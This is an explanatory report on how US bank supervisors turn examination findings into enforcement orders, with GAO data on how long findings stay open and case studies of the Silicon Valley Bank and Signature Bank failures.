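# How bank supervisors escalate findings into enforcement orders, and how the method could apply to AI developers

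## What a supervisory finding is, and the steps from finding to order

Bank supervisors are government agencies that inspect banks from the inside, look for weaknesses in their finances and management, and press them to correct those weaknesses before depositors or the public suffer losses. In the United States, examiners first describe the weakness in a confidential report or letter and tell the bank to correct it. If the bank does not, or if the weakness is serious enough from the start, the agency can escalate, which means moving to a more forceful tool. It may use a signed agreement, then a public order that a federal court can enforce, and ultimately fines, the removal of executives or the closure of the bank. Any regulator that closely watches a few complicated firms, including AI developers, will find weaknesses that don't warrant a lawsuit but are too serious to let the firm fix on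 its own schedule.

### Examinations, agencies and ratings

Which agency examines a bank depends mostly on its charter, or operating license. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System and the holding companies that own banks. It does much of this through its regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other insured state banks. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026) counts 986 institutions under the OCC in July 2026 and 2,700 under the FDIC in March. Figures in *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, add up to 705 banks under the Federal Reserve in March 2024.

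Each agency must carry out a full on-site examination of every insured bank it supervises at least once every 12 months. It can extend the interval to 18 months, generally for banks with less than $3 billion in assets that meet capital and ratings conditions. At a small bank, a team visits, assesses the bank's condition and issues a report of examination. At a large bank, according to GAO, examiners work all year. They examine particular subjects, send a supervisory letter after each examination, and write an overall report at the end of the cycle.

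Examiners also give the bank a CAMELS rating, which scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They then use their judgment, rather than an average of the six scores, to assign a composite rating on the same scale. A bank can be profitable and well capitalized and still get a poor management score, which has its own consequences.

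### The finding and where it came from

A supervisory finding is a weakness or violation that examiners report to a bank in writing and expect it to correct. The standard form is the matter requiring attention, or MRA, which goes to the bank's board of directors and management. Under the rule that took effect in November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue an MRA only for a violation of law or for imprudent conduct that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. For lesser weaknesses they can offer a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

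The Federal Reserve has two grades of finding. A matter requiring attention (MRA) concerns something important that the bank can correct over a reasonable period. A matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) is more urgent and covers significant risks to the bank's safety, significant breaches of law, potential for significant consumer harm, and old criticisms that the bank has neglected. Examiners can raise an MRA to an MRIA if the bank is slow to correct the problem. The FDIC used to call its most serious finding a matter requiring board attention (MRBA) but dropped the name with the 2026 rule. The agencies' labels never matched exactly. In 2024, according to GAO, the OCC used MRAs for both minor and serious concerns, while the FDIC sent "supervisory recommendations" for minor ones, so raw counts of findings are hard to compare across agencies.

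The MRA is older than most of the enforcement powers that now back it. The OCC and FDIC trace it to the Comptroller of the Currency's 1951 instructions to national bank examiners, in which the comments on matters requiring attention were "one of the most important sections of the report." The agencies gained the power to issue cease-and-desist orders, which require a bank to stop a practice, fifteen years later, when the U.S. Congress strengthened their authority over insured banks and savings associations in the *Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966*.

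The Federal Reserve settled its vocabulary later. Its 2008 *Standard Terminology for Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings* sorted examiners' comments into matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs), matters requiring attention (MRAs) and observations, and suggested wording for each. For an MRIA, the bank "must" act or "is required to" act. For an MRA, examiners would write "we expect" or say the board "should" act. Banks were to complete MRAs in the normal course of business and, unless circumstances changed, need not expect escalation. In 2013, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* told examiners to write "is required to" for both, adding "immediately" for an MRIA, and dropped observations as a category. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve said in its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* that it would amend the 2013 guidance to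 restore nonbinding observations. By June, observations appeared alongside MRAs and MRIAs in its *Supervisory Developments*.

The OCC and FDIC derive their authority to issue MRAs from their visitorial powers, an old term for the government's right to enter an institution and inspect its affairs. One commenter on their 2026 rule argued that the authority comes from the enforcement statute instead, and asked the agencies to state that an MRA is a warning and not a binding order. The agencies disagreed about the source and maintained that a bank must take corrective action. But they accepted that failing to correct an MRA is not, in itself, an unsafe or unsound practice, which is the statutory ground for many enforcement actions. An agency that wants to punish inaction therefore has to show something more, usually that the underlying conduct is itself unsafe or unsound or breaks a law.

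### The tools in order of force

Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act authorizes most of the stronger tools. The table follows the definitions in the OCC's staff manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), and in the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Supervisory Program Enforcement Actions Operating Manual* (2021), which covers the firms that matter most to financial stability. The table omits tools that deal only with a shortage of capital.

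| Tool | Who issues it | Legal basis | Public? | Can a court enforce it? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRA | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Power to examine | No | No | Lower rating; MRIA at the Federal Reserve; enforcement action |
| MRIA | Federal Reserve | Power to examine | No | No | Lower rating; enforcement action |
| MRBA (former) | FDIC | Power to examine | No | No | Enforcement action |
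| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | OCC, a Reserve Bank, FDIC | Agreement with no binding force | No | No | Lower rating; formal action |
| Notice of deficiency, answered by a safety-and-soundness plan | OCC | Section 39 of the same Act; OCC safety standards | No | Not until an order follows | Safety-and-soundness order, which the OCC must then issue |
| Safety-and-soundness order | OCC | Section 39 | Yes | Yes | Court action; not in itself a ground for receivership |
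| Written agreement ("formal agreement" at the OCC) | OCC, a Reserve Bank | Section 8 | Yes | No, under the OCC's manual | Cease-and-desist order; penalties |
| Consent order | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Section 8(b) | Yes | Yes | Court action; penalties; receivership if the breach is willful |
| Contested cease-and-desist order | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Section 8(b) | Yes | Yes | Same as a consent order |
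| Temporary cease-and-desist order | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Section 8(c) | Only the notice of charges, at the OCC | Yes | Court action; penalties |
| Civil money penalty | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Section 8(i) | Yes | Yes | Court action to collect |
| Removal and prohibition of an individual | OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC | Section 8(e) | Yes | Yes | Penalties |
| End of deposit insurance | FDIC | Section 8(a) | Yes | Takes effect by order | The bank loses its insured status |
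| Receivership | OCC, for national banks | Several statutory grounds | Yes | Takes effect on appointment | The bank passes out of its owners' control |

The MOU falls between the MRA and the public order. It is legally only a promise, though it resembles a formal order in that the agency drafts it, both sides sign it, and it lists what the bank will do. It does not count as one of the written agreements whose violation gives an agency grounds to act under section 8. But the OCC considers a board's violation of an MOU strong evidence that a formal action is needed.

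A notice of deficiency is a separate route to an order. The OCC publishes safety and soundness standards, and a bank that falls short of them can receive a notice even where its conduct would not justify an MRA. The manual's example is serious or repeated information security failings that the bank must address but that are unlikely to do it material financial harm. The bank generally has 30 days to submit a plan with dates. If it doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or fails in any material respect to carry one out, the OCC must order the correction, whereas at most other steps the agency decides case by case whether to go further.

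Written agreements and consent orders are both public and both signed on the bank's behalf. Under the OCC's manual, breach of a formal agreement can justify a penalty or a new order, but the agency cannot ask a federal district court to enforce the agreement itself. It can ask the court to enforce a consent order, which has the same legal effect as a cease-and-desist order imposed without the bank's consent.

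Imposing an order against the bank's will takes longer. The OCC serves a notice of charges, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision, the Comptroller makes the final decision, and the bank can appeal to a federal court of appeals. Whether or not the bank consents, an order can do more than stop a practice. It can require the bank to repay customers, limit its growth, sell assets, cancel contracts or hire qualified officers. The largest banks seldom contest an order through all these steps. Most formal actions in the Federal Reserve's program for the largest firms are consent orders, written agreements or penalties.

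The agency can add a temporary order to the notice of charges if the alleged conduct is likely to cause insolvency, drain assets or earnings, weaken the bank or otherwise harm depositors' interests before the case ends. It can also do so if the bank's books are so incomplete that examiners cannot determine its condition. The order binds the bank immediately, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in court.

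Fines came into general use late. Barnett (1976), in a statement for the FDIC, complained that for some violations a bank could face only an order to reverse the transaction or not repeat it. A holding company under financial strain could have its bank break the limits on lending to affiliates, knowing that nothing worse would follow. In 1989 Congress widened the grounds for penalties and raised the maximum to $1 million a day, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Changes Resulting from FIRREA and FDICIA*. The 1989 law also lowered the standard of harm for temporary orders and made final orders public.

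The Federal Reserve describes three tiers of penalty, none of which lists ignoring an MRA. The first, up to $5,000 a day, covers violations of law, final orders and written agreements. The second, up to $25,000 a day, covers, for example, reckless unsafe practices that form part of a pattern or cause more than a minimal loss. The third, up to $1 million a day or 1 percent of the institution's assets, covers knowing misconduct that causes a substantial loss or brings a substantial gain. Inflation adjustments had roughly doubled these daily amounts by 2021.

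To remove an individual from banking, the Federal Reserve Board must establish three things: misconduct, such as a violation of law or a breach of fiduciary duty; a resulting loss, gain or prejudice to depositors; and either personal dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The Board's lawyers apply this demanding test after their own investigation, which is separate from routine supervision.

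The last tools end the bank in its existing form. The FDIC can terminate the deposit insurance of a bank that engages in unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC can appoint a receiver to take over a national bank's affairs on several grounds, including very low capital and willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order. Violating a safety-and-soundness order or a written agreement is not one of those grounds.

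### One finding from start to finish

In an invented example, a national bank with $40 billion in assets runs its payment system on servers whose maker stopped issuing security updates two years ago. In January, OCC examiners begin a targeted examination of the bank's technology. On March 1 they send a supervisory letter containing a matter requiring attention (MRA). The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the examiners' manual for findings, requires an MRA to contain five elements, the "five Cs."

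The first element is the concern, and each MRA can have only one. In this example, the bank is processing payments on software it can no longer secure. The second is the cause, which here is that nobody at the bank is responsible for the budget for retiring old systems. If the examiners could not identify the cause, they would direct management to find it. The third is the consequence, which has to connect to the bank's finances. A ransomware attack could halt payments for days and cost the bank a material part of its earnings. The fourth is corrective action, which sets the minimum the bank must do. Here it must end its reliance on unsupported software, but examiners are not to dictate in detail how. They also cannot write "we recommend" or "management should," because a bank might read these phrases to mean the work is optional.

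The fifth element is the bank's commitment. Management has 30 days after receiving the letter to say what it will do, by when, and who is responsible. It names the chief information officer as the person responsible and promises to finish by December 31.

From then on the examiners check progress, normally every quarter, against the bank's own milestones. The bank can ask for more time if it does so in writing before the deadline, and the official who grants an extension has to record why. Suppose the bank finishes in December. The MRA becomes "pending validation," and the examiners check whether the bank has made the change and whether it works. If the bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and have already tested the new system, the examiners must rely substantially on that testing. Once satisfied, they have to close the finding and cannot hold it open to see whether the correction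 lasts. If the same weakness returns within three years of closure, they can issue a new MRA and mark it as a repeat.

If half the old servers are still running in January, the MRA is "past due." It would also be past due if the bank had finished the job but the examiners found that the fix did not work. A past-due MRA does not automatically lead to further action; the examiners and the OCC's enforcement lawyers first weigh management's willingness and ability to correct the problem, the bank's size and complexity, and the evidence of harm. If the conduct falls short of an unsafe or unsound practice, the usual next step is an MOU. If they conclude that material harm is now likely, they generally seek a cease-and-desist order instead, normally with the bank's consent.

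The OCC aims to present a proposed action to a bank within 180 days of the start of the examination that showed the need for it, which is early July for a follow-up examination that begins in January. The board then has 30 days to sign. If the board does not sign, the OCC should move promptly to a notice of charges. Once an article of the order covers the old concern, the examiners mark the MRA as "escalated."

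In this example, the order arrives about seventeen months after the letter even though the agency met all its targets, and the bank uses vulnerable servers throughout. The OCC can move faster, because its manual allows any legally supportable action at any time and calls for quicker escalation at large or complex banks. But the ordinary sequence first gives the bank a full chance to correct the problem, which takes up most of that time.

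After issuing an order, the OCC begins a second round of checking. If the order requires a plan, the OCC generally responds to the plan within 30 days and first assesses compliance within 90 days after accepting it. Examiners then mark each article of the order "in compliance" or "not in compliance." The OCC ends the order when the bank has met its essential requirements, even if some minor ones remain unmet.

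### Why banks act on findings that no court can enforce

The agencies' manuals show what a bank risks by refusing to comply, though not how often banks comply. The first risk is a worse rating. Federal Reserve examiners consider the number of open MRAs and MRIAs, among other factors, when they set a rating, and a worse rating makes stronger enforcement more likely. Under the policies that GAO reviewed in 2024, a composite rating of 3 generally led to an informal action at the Federal Reserve and was likely to lead to a formal one at the OCC. A rating of 4 or 5 generally led to formal action at both.

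Ratings also limit what a banking group may do next, which may be the greater threat to a bank that wants to expand. A holding company that wants to underwrite securities or sell insurance has to keep itself and its banks well capitalized and "well managed." For a national bank, well managed generally means a rating of 1 or 2 both overall and for management. A holding company that loses this status has to give up those activities or sign an agreement under section 4(m) of the Bank Holding Company Act. If it signs, it can continue its present business, but it needs the Federal Reserve's prior approval to enter new activities of this kind or to buy companies engaged in them. The Federal Reserve notes that the largest firms could not carry on many of their core activities without this status. National banks face a parallel rule for their financial subsidiaries, and if the problem lasts 180 days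 after notice, the OCC can require them to sell those subsidiaries.

The third reason is that a finding can lead to an enforcement action. The OCC and FDIC acknowledge that examiners sometimes lay the ground for one when they identify an unsafe or unsound practice in a report or letter. This written record probably also increases the penalty, because the higher penalty tiers require recklessness or knowledge, and a board that has already answered a letter describing the problem will struggle to claim it didn't know.

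Investors and customers add little to this pressure in the early stages because findings are confidential. A bank also may not disclose a nonpublic action, such as an MOU, except as the OCC's regulations allow. Until an order becomes public, the pressure to correct a finding comes almost entirely from what the bank expects its supervisor to do. Congress requires the agency to issue a cease-and-desist order if a bank fails to correct a reported problem in its anti-money-laundering program. In other areas, the supervisor usually has discretion over the next step, and a bank that has seen deadlines pass without consequence has less reason to hurry.

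## How long findings stay open: United States data, 2018 to 2023

Most findings at US banks close within two years, but more than a quarter of those from the OCC and the Federal Reserve stay open longer. GAO calculated this from the agencies' records of when each finding opened and closed, for findings issued between January 2018 and May 2023. It began studying the subject after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and it criticized how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC escalate findings.

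### How quickly findings close

| Supervisor and banks | Findings | Closed within two years | Closed in third year | Closed in fourth year | Open longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 6,775 | 72% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Federal Reserve | 6,866 | 72% | 15% | 8% | about 5% |
| FDIC, banks under continuous examination | 3,793 | 80% | 14% | 2% | about 4% |
| FDIC, other banks | 1,553 | 89% | 6% | no data | no data |

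All the percentages are estimates. For the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, the last column is 100 minus the sum of the other percentages.

The FDIC keeps about 55 larger, more complex or riskier banks under continuous examination and examines the other 2,850 or so at intervals. For these, GAO could use only the most serious findings, the MRBAs, and only from July 2020, because the FDIC had previously recorded them in groups. All of these findings were less than three years old when the data ended.

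The table does not show that the FDIC's banks correct problems fastest, because the 3,793 findings at its larger banks include minor recommendations, which officials expect a bank to deal with within months. The Federal Reserve may not put minor concerns in writing, so its findings are probably more serious on average. The agencies may also have applied different tests before closing a finding. OCC examiners had to keep checking until satisfied that the correction would last, which may explain part of the OCC's larger share of very old findings.

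At the end of May 2023, about 9% of the findings that the OCC issued in 2018 were still open, at least four years and five months later. They belonged to 26 institutions, and about half were linked to an enforcement action. OCC policy favored further action when deficiencies had continued for more than about three years, particularly if the bank had made too little progress. The OCC may still have followed its policy on the other half, since a bank could be making steady progress on a long project. In a sample of 101 findings at 19 institutions, GAO found no case where the OCC failed to act when its criteria for escalation appeared to be met, but GAO did not select the sample to represent all banks.

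Banks usually promise to finish much sooner. In a sample of closed FDIC findings, the median time from the finding to the promised completion date was 202 days at large banks, 169 at regional banks and 105 at small ones. The Federal Reserve required a promised date only for its more urgent findings, the MRIAs. Banks gave no specific date for 30 of the 100 Federal Reserve findings in GAO's sample where a date would have applied. All the OCC-supervised banks in the sample gave dates.

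A weakness exists before GAO starts counting how long the finding stays open, because examiners must first finish their work, agree on the conclusions and write the letter. At one large bank, the Federal Reserve sent only 89 of 160 communications within its target of 60 days after the examination closed, and the late ones missed the target by a median of 28 days.

### Estimating durations from unfinished cases

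GAO estimated how long findings stayed open using the life-table method, a statistical technique that accounts for cases that have not yet ended. Many findings were still open when the data ended on May 31, 2023. Averaging only the closed findings would have left out the slowest cases, and counting every open finding as slow would have been wrong because some were only weeks old.

Suppose an agency issues 100 findings on various dates. During their first year, 40 close and another 20 drop out of the data because the data end before their first anniversary. Of the 40 findings left at the start of the second year, 15 close and 10 more drop out.

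The calculation takes each year separately. Findings lost during a year were under observation for about half of it on average, so the usual convention counts each as half a finding. In the first year the number exposed to the chance of closing is therefore 100 − 10 = 90, and 40/90, or 44%, close. In the second year it is 40 − 5 = 35, and 15/35, or 43%, close. To find the share still open after two years, multiply the shares that stayed open in each year:

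(1 − 40/90) × (1 − 15/35) = 0.556 × 0.571 = 0.317, or about 32%.

A simple count gives 45% still open after two years, because only 55 of the 100 findings are known to have closed. This is too high, since it counts all 30 lost findings as open for the full two years. Dropping those 30 gives 15 out of 70, or 21%, which is too low because it removes recent findings that are still open but keeps equally recent ones that closed quickly.

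The method assumes that findings GAO could no longer track would have closed at the same pace as those it could. This assumption is fairly safe here, because GAO stopped tracking a finding when the data ended, not because the bank had neglected it. The assumption would fail if newer findings were harder to correct or if examiners had become slower to close them. The estimates for a finding's later years also rest on fewer cases. Only findings issued before June 2020 could have entered their fourth year by the time the data ended, so the fourth-year figures mostly describe findings from before the pandemic.

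### Which subjects take longest

The OCC findings that stayed open for more than four years mainly concerned commercial credit (lending to businesses, including on commercial property), enterprise governance and operations (how the bank as a whole is run), and information technology. OCC examiners told GAO that technology and enterprise-wide problems can take longer because they are complex and need more resources. FDIC examiners at one institution similarly said that large banks can need longer, especially when several business units have to act together.

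However, the same three subjects were also the most common among all the OCC's findings, so they would account for many of the old findings even if findings on them closed at an ordinary pace. GAO does not give a closure rate for each subject.

An older Federal Reserve report offers some evidence that governance findings take longer to close. In mid-2019, governance and controls accounted for over 60% of outstanding findings at the firms that mattered most to financial stability, but "over half" of the findings issued to them in the previous five years. The category included technology, internal audit and controls against money laundering. Slower closure would make the category's share larger among open findings than among new ones, though the figures are too rough to show how much slower it was. For commercial credit, GAO reports no particular explanation from examiners.

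### Why a finding stays open

Some banks do not correct the problems examiners find. OCC examiners criticized one community bank in GAO's sample for inadequate risk assessments and weak management of credit risk. About three months later, they began examining the bank's financial technology business, where they found two violations of law, and they required a safety-and-soundness plan. The bank did not comply with the plan and kept expanding the business aggressively. After the next annual examination, the OCC moved to a formal enforcement action.

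Other banks are working on the problem, but the fix takes a long time. Federal Reserve examiners told GAO that management sometimes needs one or two annual examination cycles just to understand the root cause. For example, a bank with customer records spread across several old systems may have to agree on common definitions before it can replace any of those systems. Examiners can require temporary protections in the meantime, so a finding can stay open for years while the immediate danger falls.

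A finding can also stay open after the bank believes it has fixed the problem, because the supervisor has not yet confirmed that the fix works or will last. The best evidence on this delay is *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. It covers 15 findings at 13 large US and foreign banks, excluding the very largest US firms. Six of the findings came from horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same subject at several banks. Examiners closed one of these six about six weeks after the bank submitted its evidence, and the other five took several months.

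GAO's closure rates combine all these delays because GAO counts from the day a finding is issued to the day it is closed. The Federal Reserve also had trouble separating them. When a senior officer asked how long examiners took to validate corrections after banks submitted their evidence, staff had to collect the information by hand.

### The dispute over proving that a correction lasts

Banks complain that they remain under criticism for problems they have already fixed. The OIG acknowledged that the wait may frustrate them. The wait can also hurt their ratings. A bank cannot close a finding itself, even after it has finished the work, and the OIG noted that the Federal Reserve's guidance set no time limit for closing one.

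Supervisors wait to close a finding because a correction can look complete and then fail. For example, a bank with a backlog of suspicious payments to review might hire temporary staff and clear it by March. Examiners visiting in April would see no backlog, but they couldn't yet tell whether the permanent staff would keep up after the temporary workers left. If they closed the finding then, they might have to start again a year later. OCC officials told GAO that findings stayed open as long as they did partly because it took time to test whether corrections were effective and sustainable.

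The OIG's cases do not give much support to this defense. The OIG attributed the delays mainly to examiners leaving the final check until the next annual horizontal review. Closing a finding also required agreement among the bank's own examination team, the leaders of the horizontal review and an oversight group. Neither the wait nor the required agreement tested whether a correction would last. If the bank's work is incomplete, late checking can also let the weakness persist and perhaps get worse in the meantime. However, examiners were often asking banks for more information during those months, so some of the first submissions may have been inadequate. The OIG picked the six findings by judgment, and they are too few to show how common the problem is.

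The Federal Reserve has since moved toward the banks' position. Under principles it issued in October 2025, examiners test a correction themselves only if the bank's internal audit department has an unsatisfactory rating. Otherwise they review the auditors' work for completeness and quality. This should shorten the wait, but it makes the audit department's rating much more important. An official told the OIG that examiners review these departments roughly once every three years, and the OIG suggested that the Federal Reserve consider doing so more often.

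### How many findings are outstanding

The most recent official counts cover the Federal Reserve's own findings at the end of 2025. The averages in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Group | Firms | Open MRAs and MRIAs | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US global systemically important banks | 8 | 121 | 15 |
| Other US firms with at least $100 billion in assets | 16 | 162 | 10 |
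| Foreign firms with at least $100 billion in US assets | 17 | 174 | 10 |
| US regional firms, $10 billion to $100 billion | 98 | 154 | 1.6 |
| US community firms, under $10 billion | 3,316 | 1,007 | 0.3 |

The three groups of large firms had 457 open findings in total, down from 1,311 for the corresponding groups in mid-2019. Only the totals are comparable, because in 2019 the Federal Reserve counted four foreign firms with the largest US banks. Firms have also merged or crossed the size thresholds since then, but reclassification alone cannot explain a fall of about two-thirds. At community and regional firms, the number of open findings fell notably during 2025, to roughly its level before the 2023 bank failures.

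Counts from 2026 onward will be harder to interpret because a finding can leave the count without any change at the bank. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve began reviewing every outstanding safety-and-soundness finding against its new principles. By the end of March, examiners had closed a number of findings that banks had fully corrected, and had closed or downgraded others that did not meet the new standard.

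*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Part of that increase came from a revised definition of "well managed" that took effect in January 2026.

### The decline in public enforcement

Open findings and public orders would both fall if banks were correcting problems faster or if supervisors had become more lenient. In July 2026 Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell tried to tell these explanations apart in Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?*, a study of the formal enforcement actions that the three agencies published from 2015 to 2025. They compared annual averages before and after the pandemic and found that actions fell by nearly 50% at the Federal Reserve and by 25% at the FDIC, but rose by 4% at the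 OCC. The OCC's increase came almost entirely from a jump in 2024 that they could not explain.

The number of banks fell by about 30% over the same period, which accounts for some of the decline. After adjusting for this, Klein and Connell found that the FDIC's rate was roughly flat and the OCC's had risen. The Federal Reserve lost only 16% of its banks, so this explains little of the decline in its actions. Contrary to expectations, all three agencies averaged fewer actions a year under the heads President Biden appointed than under their immediate predecessors.

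Klein and Connell suspect the Federal Reserve of leniency. They doubt that the state-chartered banks it supervises have become so much better behaved than those the FDIC supervises, since most banks in both groups are fairly small. This comparison is a good argument, but an indirect one, because public actions leave out MRAs, MOUs and other private supervisory work. The Federal Reserve could have replaced some orders with confidential pressure. Klein and Connell accept that possibility but consider such a shift a form of leniency too. They also criticize the new principles for deferring more to banks' own view of whether they have fixed a problem.

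The trend continued in 2025. Dela Cruz and Shahbaz (2026), writing for S&P Global, found that US regulators issued a record low number of severe enforcement actions that year and ended 62 existing ones, the most since 2019.

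## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank: findings that did not become orders

A fall in public enforcement matters most if some banks needed an order and did not get one in time. Official reviewers concluded that supervisors acted too slowly at two large banks that failed in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies and their investors, had 31 open findings when the state closed it on March 10, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors were still drafting a memorandum of understanding (MOU). Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days later with liquidity findings open since 2018. The FDIC had taken enforcement action against it only the day before it failed. The FDIC first estimated that the two failures would cost its insurance fund $22.5 billion.

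### SVB's growth and lighter supervision, 2018 to 2020

SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to $113 billion at the end of 2020 and $209 billion at the end of 2021. Start-ups deposited the money they raised from venture capital firms, and SVB put much of it into long-term government and mortgage bonds.

This created two dangers that could trigger each other. One was liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash when customers withdraw. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The other was interest-rate risk, because a bond bought when rates are low loses market value when rates rise. A bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can leave the drop out of its reported profits, but if customers withdraw enough money, it has to sell the bond and take the loss.

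Supervision of SVB became lighter while the bank grew. After Congress loosened the rules for midsize banks in 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision program from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, the higher threshold delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020.

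The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the model that guided examination hours recommended 50 hours on SVB's liquidity in each of 2019 and 2020, compared with 3,920 hours on its lending in 2019 and 2,880 in 2020. One official said the Federal Reserve had developed the model solely for banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

Examiners noticed SVB's funding problem early. In a March 2019 report, they wrote that the bank depended on venture capital and private equity firms whose deposits moved in large, irregular amounts, and they issued an MRA on liquidity risk management. But they gave liquidity a 1, the best score, because the bank had ample cash and could borrow on good terms. They noted the volatile deposits again in April 2020 and again gave liquidity a 1. From 2017 to 2021, they rated the bank's management and overall condition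 2, or satisfactory.

When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve classified SVB as low risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants. It canceled five planned examinations of the bank.

### The MOU that supervisors dropped in 2021

In February 2021, examiners sent SVB a letter about its technology that included three MRIAs, and told management that an enforcement action would follow. They considered an MOU and a management rating of 3. Because the group had more than $50 billion in assets, lawyers at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington had to review the MOU. Supervisors chose to monitor the bank's progress instead, and the Federal Reserve later found that staff had dropped the MOU because they felt policymakers would not pursue it at that time. In May 2021, supervisors gave the bank the same satisfactory ratings as before, including another 1 for liquidity.

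SVB then moved into the large-bank program, and a new team took over its supervision. In its first major examination, the team found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity, and on November 2, 2021 it issued six findings, two of them MRIAs. SVB's stress tests, which estimate how much cash a bank would need in a crisis, relied on comparisons with banks that were not very similar. SVB did not separate its deposits finely enough to predict which ones customers would withdraw, and it had not fully tested its plan for raising emergency cash.

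Examiners proposed a lower liquidity rating and discussed a lower management rating. But other examiners had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and supervisors in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence to reverse that judgment. They put off the ratings for six months and planned another examination.

### From the downgrade to the failure

That governance examination began in March 2022. On May 31, supervisors issued three more MRIAs, finding that the board's oversight was inadequate, the risk-management program was ineffective, and internal auditors did not challenge management enough. They presented lower ratings to SVB's board on July 21 and sent the formal letter on August 17. They cut the composite and management ratings to 3 and rated the holding company's governance "deficient-1," the third of four grades. They also cut the liquidity rating from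 1 to 2, which was still satisfactory.

The downgrade's one quick effect came in September, when the Federal Reserve notified the group that it was no longer well managed and therefore faced the usual limits on expansion.

A deficient-1 rating also creates a presumption that the Federal Reserve will take informal enforcement action, so supervisors began work on an MOU. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that they started the action in July 2022, but the Federal Reserve's own review and the Federal Reserve OIG connect the plan to the August letter. The July date probably refers to the presentation to SVB's board. That date also fits better with the Federal Reserve's statement that the MOU took "more than seven months" to develop, because the bank failed less than seven months after August 17.

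The San Francisco Reserve Bank, supervision staff in Washington, the Board's lawyers and California's bank regulator took part in drafting the MOU. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. The draft was on its way to the California regulator for another review when the bank failed.

By then the bank's finances had deteriorated. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. SVB's managers expected rates to fall and removed the bank's hedges, contracts that would have protected it against the rise. Over the year, unrealized losses on its bonds grew from $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion, more than its $15.5 billion of equity. From July, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. It slowly arranged some more funding and switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests.

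Examiners issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk on November 15, after SVB told them that its interest income was about to fall. They planned to lower its market-risk rating to 3 early in 2023. On December 1, they told senior officials that clients had moved a net $49 billion out of SVB that year, and that liquidity would be the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. But when they discussed ratings in January, they did not propose a lower score for liquidity.

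On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and requested another $100 billion for March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

### Signature Bank: liquidity findings open for five years

Signature Bank had about $110 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had long lent mainly against apartment and commercial buildings. In 2018 and 2019 it began serving private equity firms, and it also did a lot of business with cryptocurrency companies. Like SVB, it relied heavily on uninsured deposits. According to GAO, its assets grew by 134% from 2019 to 2021, compared with 198% at SVB and a median of 33% at 19 similar banks.

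The FDIC's examiners criticized Signature's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan in 2018. In 2019 they issued 18 more recommendations on liquidity and 12 on sensitivity to market risk. They also lowered the liquidity rating from 2 to 3 because the bank could not properly judge how a sudden loss of funding would affect it. They issued no new liquidity recommendations in 2020 or 2021, but the bank had not dealt with the earlier ones, and several from 2018 were still open when it failed.

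A liquidity rating of 3 did not lead to enforcement because FDIC examiners used the composite rating to decide whether to act. FDIC policy allowed action at any rating if the circumstances justified it. But officials told GAO that they used the policy's 11 other factors only after deciding to act, to choose between formal and informal action.

At SVB, the new team found the liquidity problems sixteen months before the bank failed and spent much of that time building a case. The FDIC had known about Signature's liquidity problems for more than four years and had already lowered the bank's rating, so a lack of evidence does little to explain the delay there.

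### Why supervisors did not act sooner

GAO focused on vague criteria. The Federal Reserve gave examiners ten factors to consider before escalating, including the number of open findings and how material they were, but did not specify how many findings were too many or what counted as material. Officials said examiners needed this discretion because fixed criteria might not fit new risks. There is little evidence that vagueness caused the delay at SVB, though clearer criteria might have helped. Most of the SVB examiners GAO interviewed found the procedures clear and easy to apply, and the Federal Reserve had one fairly specific trigger, the presumption that followed a deficient-1 rating. Supervisors lost time gathering evidence before that rating and drafting the enforcement action after it.

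A deadline would have helped the drafting. Under the OCC's current 180-day target, SVB would have received a proposal around September 10, 2022, six months before it failed. The Federal Reserve mentions no deadline in its account of the drafting, and the participants could always find a reason to wait for the next examination.

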